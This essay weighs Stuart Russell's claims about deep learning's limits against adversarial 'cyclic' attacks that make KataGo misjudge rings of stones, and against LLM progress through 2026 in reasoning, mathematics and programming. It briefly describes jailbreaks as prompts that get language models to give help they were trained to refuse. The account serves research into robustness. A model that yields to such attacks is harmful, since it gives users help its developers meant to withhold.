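People have blind spots too. Many optical illusions still work on viewers who know the trick, and professionals had used KataGo for years as a playing partner and analysis tool without, as far as Wang and colleagues know, exploiting its problem with rings. But someone who sees two equal lines as unequal can measure them, and a Go player who knows about the trap can count the ring's liberties. KataGo's nearest equivalent to such checking is search, and even very large amounts of search did not reliably prevent the mistake.

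The results can also be read more favourably for deep learning, because KataGo needed relatively little computing power to learn to beat any fixed adversary. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might produce a full defence. They suggest faster ways of finding attacks, or a program that keeps learning while its opponents look for weaknesses. Such training might well make KataGo reliable in practice. But if it needs separate training for small rings, oblong rings and rings with different stones inside, it is still learning the concept in pieces, as Russell suggested.

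The most serious objection to blaming deep networks is that self-play may be at fault. ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt are also vulnerable to cyclic attacks. The first three, which are open source, learned in broadly the same way as KataGo, and the other two probably did. A program that plays only against itself sees only the kinds of position its own style produces. If it never tries to surround a large ring, it never loses one, so nothing corrects its evaluation of rings as safe. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause now that the vision transformer has failed in the same way.

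If they are right, the same network might learn to judge rings properly by training against more varied opponents. One other method is to train a population of players with different strategies, as DeepMind did for the video game StarCraft II. Another, used for the board game Stratego in the program DeepNash, aims for a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Tseng and colleagues tested neither method in Go, so their experiments do not show whether self-play or deep learning is responsible.

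However, a lack of examples cannot be the full explanation. After December 2022, KataGo trained on many positions in which the safety of a ring decided the game, but what it learned did not carry over well to slightly different rings. A person who learns to count one ring's liberties can count another's. KataGo's difficulty with new rings is the strongest support the Go research gives to Russell's claim about poor generalisation.

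### From KataGo to other networks

KataGo is only partly a deep network, which complicates any general conclusion. In his Senate testimony, Russell described AlphaGo as a traditional game-playing program that explores a tree of moves and uses deep networks as components. KataGo has the same structure, along with exact code for the rules, which makes it a simple example of the modular design that Russell expects the field to return to. The fault still began in the network, whose judgements misled the search, but correct rules elsewhere in the system did not prevent it.

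Language models show a similar gap between ability and robustness. Tseng and colleagues note that these models, like image classifiers, fail badly on inputs designed to make them fail. The best-known examples are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. As with KataGo, training that blocks one version of an attack may leave another working. But a jailbroken model often has to understand a request well to carry it out. Its failure is that it complies, so jailbreaks are better evidence that robustness lags behind capability than that language models lack concepts.

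Russell offered a closer parallel in an interview with CNN (2023). He said that a language model's training data contains thousands or millions of chess games, but by about move 18 a game may be unlike any of them, and the model may then choose a move that makes no sense. He suggested that it might have no internal model of the world, though he was also convinced that language models were "a piece of the puzzle" of general intelligence. He was describing the models of early 2023. A current model can also write a program to count a ring's liberties, which KataGo cannot do when its network misjudges a ring.

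The Go research therefore supports Russell's qualified claim, with its "may sometimes", much better than it supports a claim about all deep networks. A program can beat every human in ordinary games and still misjudge something simple in rare positions, even after training aimed at that mistake. To find out whether the cause is deep learning or self-play, researchers would need to train a strong Go network without self-play and attack it just as hard.

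## Russell's claims about scaling against the record of language models

KataGo plays only Go, while Russell's claims about AGI mostly concern LLMs. He has been making these claims since before ChatGPT existed, so they can now be compared with more than four years of results.

### The 2022 forecast

In *If We Succeed*, published about half a year before ChatGPT, Russell thought that language understanding might advance as much in the next decade as image understanding had in the last. That would allow useful personal assistants, good tutoring systems, and search engines that answer questions after reading almost everything people have ever written. Such assistants and search engines were in wide use by 2024, so he was right about them and, if anything, too cautious about the timing. Tutoring systems have come more slowly. According to Stellar Moments, Russell thought in February 2026 that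 AI tutors at least as good as human ones were technically feasible for schools, and that the obstacle was how hard it is to make money in education.

In the same essay, Russell forecast a return to modular systems within a decade. They would replace end-to-end deep learning, in which one network learns to handle every step from raw input to final output. The modules would be based on logic and probability, and deep networks would still be crucial for connecting them to images, sounds and other raw data. He acknowledged that many others disagreed, and gave six reasons for his view.

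| Russell's reason | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deep learning generalises unreliably and needs too much data | Still partly true, as the Go research shows |
| Flagship projects such as self-driving cars may fail | Driverless taxis now operate commercially |
| Systems that reason with explicit knowledge are more rigorous and transparent | True of proof checkers, but the leading models are still opaque |
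| Circuits are limited in how they express general knowledge | True of a single pass, but chains of thought and code get around much of the problem |
| Learning from few examples requires prior knowledge | True, but networks get much of this knowledge from their general training |
| Supplying knowledge can improve a system without more training data | True, and LLM users do it by adding documents or instructions to a prompt |

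The last two reasons describe real advantages, but LLMs turned out to have them too. A lawyer can give a model a new statute in plain English and ask questions about it without writing logical formulas or retraining the model. This removed much of the practical pressure to switch methods.

Russell's example of the modular approach was Waymo's self-driving cars. In January 2026 he told a German newspaper that whole streets in San Francisco were full of driverless cars. But Waymo has moved from the design he described towards end-to-end training, so its success doesn't clearly support his forecast. In December 2025 the company described a large model that it trains as a whole. The model also produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads, and a separate component checks the paths the model proposes, so the system now mixes the two approaches.

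The best evidence for the modular forecast comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. A group of independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines.

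A proof checker is much like the modules Russell had in mind, because it applies fixed rules of logic and its language has variables and recursion. But he expected logic to do the reasoning and networks to handle perception, whereas in the Riemann proof the network worked out the argument and logic checked it. An LLM divides the work in a similar way when it writes a program for an ordinary computer to run. The leading systems of 2026 do use logical modules, but most of their general knowledge is still in the network. The forecast is about half right so far, with more than five years left to run.

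### The plateau

In July 2023 Russell said that training LLMs on ever more text was "starting to hit a brick wall", as Business Insider's *Generative AI tools are quickly 'running out of text'* (2023) reported. The research group Epoch had estimated that developers would probably use up all high-quality text before 2026. In 2025 Russell told New Scientist that the benefits of conventional scaling had visibly "plateaued" about a year earlier, as quoted in Futurism's *Tip the Scales*. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* quotes him calling the gains since GPT-4 "incremental and expensive". That December he told The Times that LLMs "may have reached pretty much the plateau" because the high-quality text had run out, as Whitworth's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* reported.

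A shortage of text should harm pretraining most, since that is the stage in which an LLM learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts, so lower is better. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's losses since GPT-3.5. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, reported that Pachocki hoped AI companies could use such figures to coordinate a slowdown. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with the losses at Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. Loss had continued to fall at both companies, so pretraining was still improving.

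Overall capability grew faster than before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses an index combining many tests, dates a 90% acceleration in the best score to April 2024. That is close to when, in Russell's account, everyone could see that scaling had stalled. Both observations could be correct, because the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Russell's remark to The Times, which was about LLMs, looks much less accurate than his remark to New Scientist, which was about scaling "in the conventional sense".

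The index should be read with caution. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale exists on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement, which makes it hard to say whether progress is speeding up or hitting a wall. Solving a famous open problem is a more concrete test. Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts that each solved a well-known open problem in mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed six weeks later. Only a week before the proof, forecasters had expected one in 2035, as the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky noted in a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

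Another October result bears on Russell's argument about circuits. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that any algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time, by finding faster algorithms. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of simple conditions. Anthropic's paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reported that a Claude model had found the core of the company's algorithm with no human input. The algorithm is a general rule for cases of any size, so a system built around a circuit had discovered the kind of knowledge that Russell thinks circuits handle badly. In November both companies also released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP.

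Russell hedged his remark with "may", but as a description of LLMs it was wrong within a year.

### Where the gains came from

Much of the progress came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check scores the results, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. Because the model generates its own training data, a shortage of human text matters less. The method works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming.

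Kaplan's argument against relying on loss alone gives a rough way to separate the effects of pretraining from those of reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so if two models have the same loss but different abilities, something other than pretraining must explain the gap. The figures below come from a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Pretraining losses from different companies are not comparable, because each company measures them with its own code.

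| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

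GPT-4.5, OpenAI's attempt at a much larger pretrained model, scored 10 points above GPT-4o. The reasoning model o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o with about the same loss, and o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o. Larger-scale pretraining therefore still helped, contrary to the plateau claim, but reinforcement learning and longer reasoning helped more. This is consistent with Russell's view that scaling up the old method was a poor bet.

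Kaplan goes further, writing that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that figure includes reinforcement learning. A common outside estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023, is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If that is roughly right, many of the 2026 models used at most five times as much computing power as GPT-4, and it is hard to attribute the difference in their abilities mainly to size. One commenter on the post thinks Anthropic's largest models used more.

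Computing power still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, presumably because researchers need a great deal of it to find better algorithms. Models can also use more of it when they answer. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent gains came mostly from this extra computing. Wiblin (2026) lists Ord's analysis in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* A company can therefore spend far more on computing without training a much larger model.

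### Scaling or breakthroughs

In January 2026 Russell told the German newspaper that reasoning models were closer to AGI than LLMs alone but probably not close enough, and that AGI would need new ideas. A month later, according to Infinity Compliance, he said, "I've never really bought into this scaling argument". He also rejected the newer version of the argument, in which companies scale up reasoning by exploring more lines of thought. He compared the industry to engineers who see a steam generator the size of a living room and try to make a power station by building a bigger one.

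Whether the 2026 record counts against Russell depends on what he means by scaling. If he means enlarging a model and its pretraining data, he has a good case, because most of the gains came from other improvements. Many experts shared his doubts. In a survey of 475 AI researchers that Russell helped to organise, 76% thought that scaling up LLMs was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, Live Science reported. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that making models another 100 times larger would make a difference but not transform them (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). He expected a new age of research to begin in 2026.

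But in 2026 Russell made a broader complaint, that the field was "stuck in a paradigm that is fundamentally impoverished", by which he meant training circuits. Reinforcement learning and chains of thought are better ways to train and use circuits, so the results of 2026 came from within that paradigm. He could reply that these methods are among the new ideas he had called for. That would defend his claim that size was not enough, but it would contradict his claim that the field was stuck, since the field had produced those ideas.

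In the January interview Russell also gave older methods some credit, describing reasoning models as LLMs combined with classical algorithms that work systematically through many possible steps. This description fits KataGo better than it fits the openly documented reasoning models, which mostly write one long chain of thought without a separate search program. Reinforcement learning trains these models to try alternatives and detect their mistakes within that text.

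The breakthroughs Russell named in advance are a fairer test. In 2022 he wrote that general-purpose AI would need conceptual advances in several areas, including language understanding, decision-making over long timescales and the cumulative use of knowledge in learning, and he called the language systems of the day "brittle and often parrot-like". The models of 2026 are far better at language, though they still make odd mistakes. They are also much better at long tasks and can complete some software projects that would take a skilled person two working days.

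Existing methods, with many improvements, have delivered much of two of the three advances but little of the third, cumulative learning. A deployed model generally keeps the same weights from one conversation to the next, so it relies on notes and documents instead of gradually becoming more expert, as a person would. This gap is important because Russell defined general-purpose AI by its ability to learn new tasks quickly.

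Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, calls it a "neverending shell game" when sceptics ask for new evidence after each success (Aaronson 2026, *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*). The criticism would apply to Russell if he now said that long tasks and language had never mattered. It does not apply to Russell's point about cumulative learning, because he made that point in 2022.

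The sceptics also have a point about which tasks have improved most. Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he finds alarming because AI research is partly testable. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect rapid progress to continue but see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. If the chasm persists, even spectacular results in mathematics would be little guide to how soon AI will learn to run a school or judge a political compromise. Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender were harsher, arguing in MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that the summer's mathematical results were less new than they looked. The Riemann proof came two months later and is much harder to dismiss in that way.

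Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also separates test scores from general intelligence, but he is far more optimistic than Russell. He expects AGI within two to three years, according to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. He proposes giving a system only the scientific knowledge available before 1901 and testing whether it can derive Einstein's discoveries of 1905. By Russell's definition, AGI had not arrived by December 2026, so Russell's claim that scaling alone will not produce it has not failed. But the claim is getting less useful as a forecast, because no leading company relies on scaling alone.

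In his reported interviews in autumn 2026, Russell discussed controlling AI and did not revisit scaling. In November he warned that models anyone can download might within a year become as dangerous as weapons in billions of hands, as Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reported. He evidently expects existing methods to become dangerous soon. This is consistent with his doubts about AGI, since a system could help someone make a biological weapon without being able to learn every human task.

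### Programming and the investment bubble

Russell told The Times in December 2025 that the evidence for AI's usefulness was "pretty mixed", even in routine programming. Two months later he said independent studies suggested the reported gains might be illusory. He did not name the studies, but a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, fits his description. Experienced programmers in the trial took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster.

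The trial used tools from early 2025, and programmers now use AI very differently. Anthropic said in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude also led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents had completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the rate in March.

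None of these figures measures productivity directly. A company could let AI write nearly all its code and still lose time checking it, and OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the tasks in that group. Outside evidence is scarce. METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and both were very uncertain how to interpret it. Still, AI companies probably wouldn't hand over so much of their own work to AI if it slowed them down. Russell's doubt was reasonable when applied to the tools of 2025, but it is probably wrong about those of late 2026.

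His financial forecast is harder to judge. In October 2025 he warned that investors could "run for the exits" and compared the situation with the 1980s, when AI funding collapsed because the systems made no money, according to The Decoder's *Warnings about runaway expectations are growing louder throughout the AI industry*. By January 2026 he gave a 75% chance that the bubble would burst and a 25% chance that breakthroughs would come in time to prevent it. That month, Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher concerned about safety, called a stall in progress "a minority scenario" in *'We could hit a wall'* (2026).

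In February Russell estimated that the industry would invest $3 trillion from 2026 to 2028 and said that returns were "nowhere close" to justifying it. According to Anthropic's November 2026 filing, its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. But the company still made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter and had about $895 billion in future spending commitments. If there is a bubble, it had not burst by early December.

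Russell gave no date for the crash, so his forecast has not failed either. It is weak because he treats a crash and a breakthrough as alternatives. Investors in railways and the early internet lost fortunes on technologies that worked, because competition drove prices down or the profits came too late. AI companies could also lose money on technology that works, especially since some of them give away good models for free, as Russell pointed out in 2025. A crash would therefore be weak evidence that he was right about circuits.
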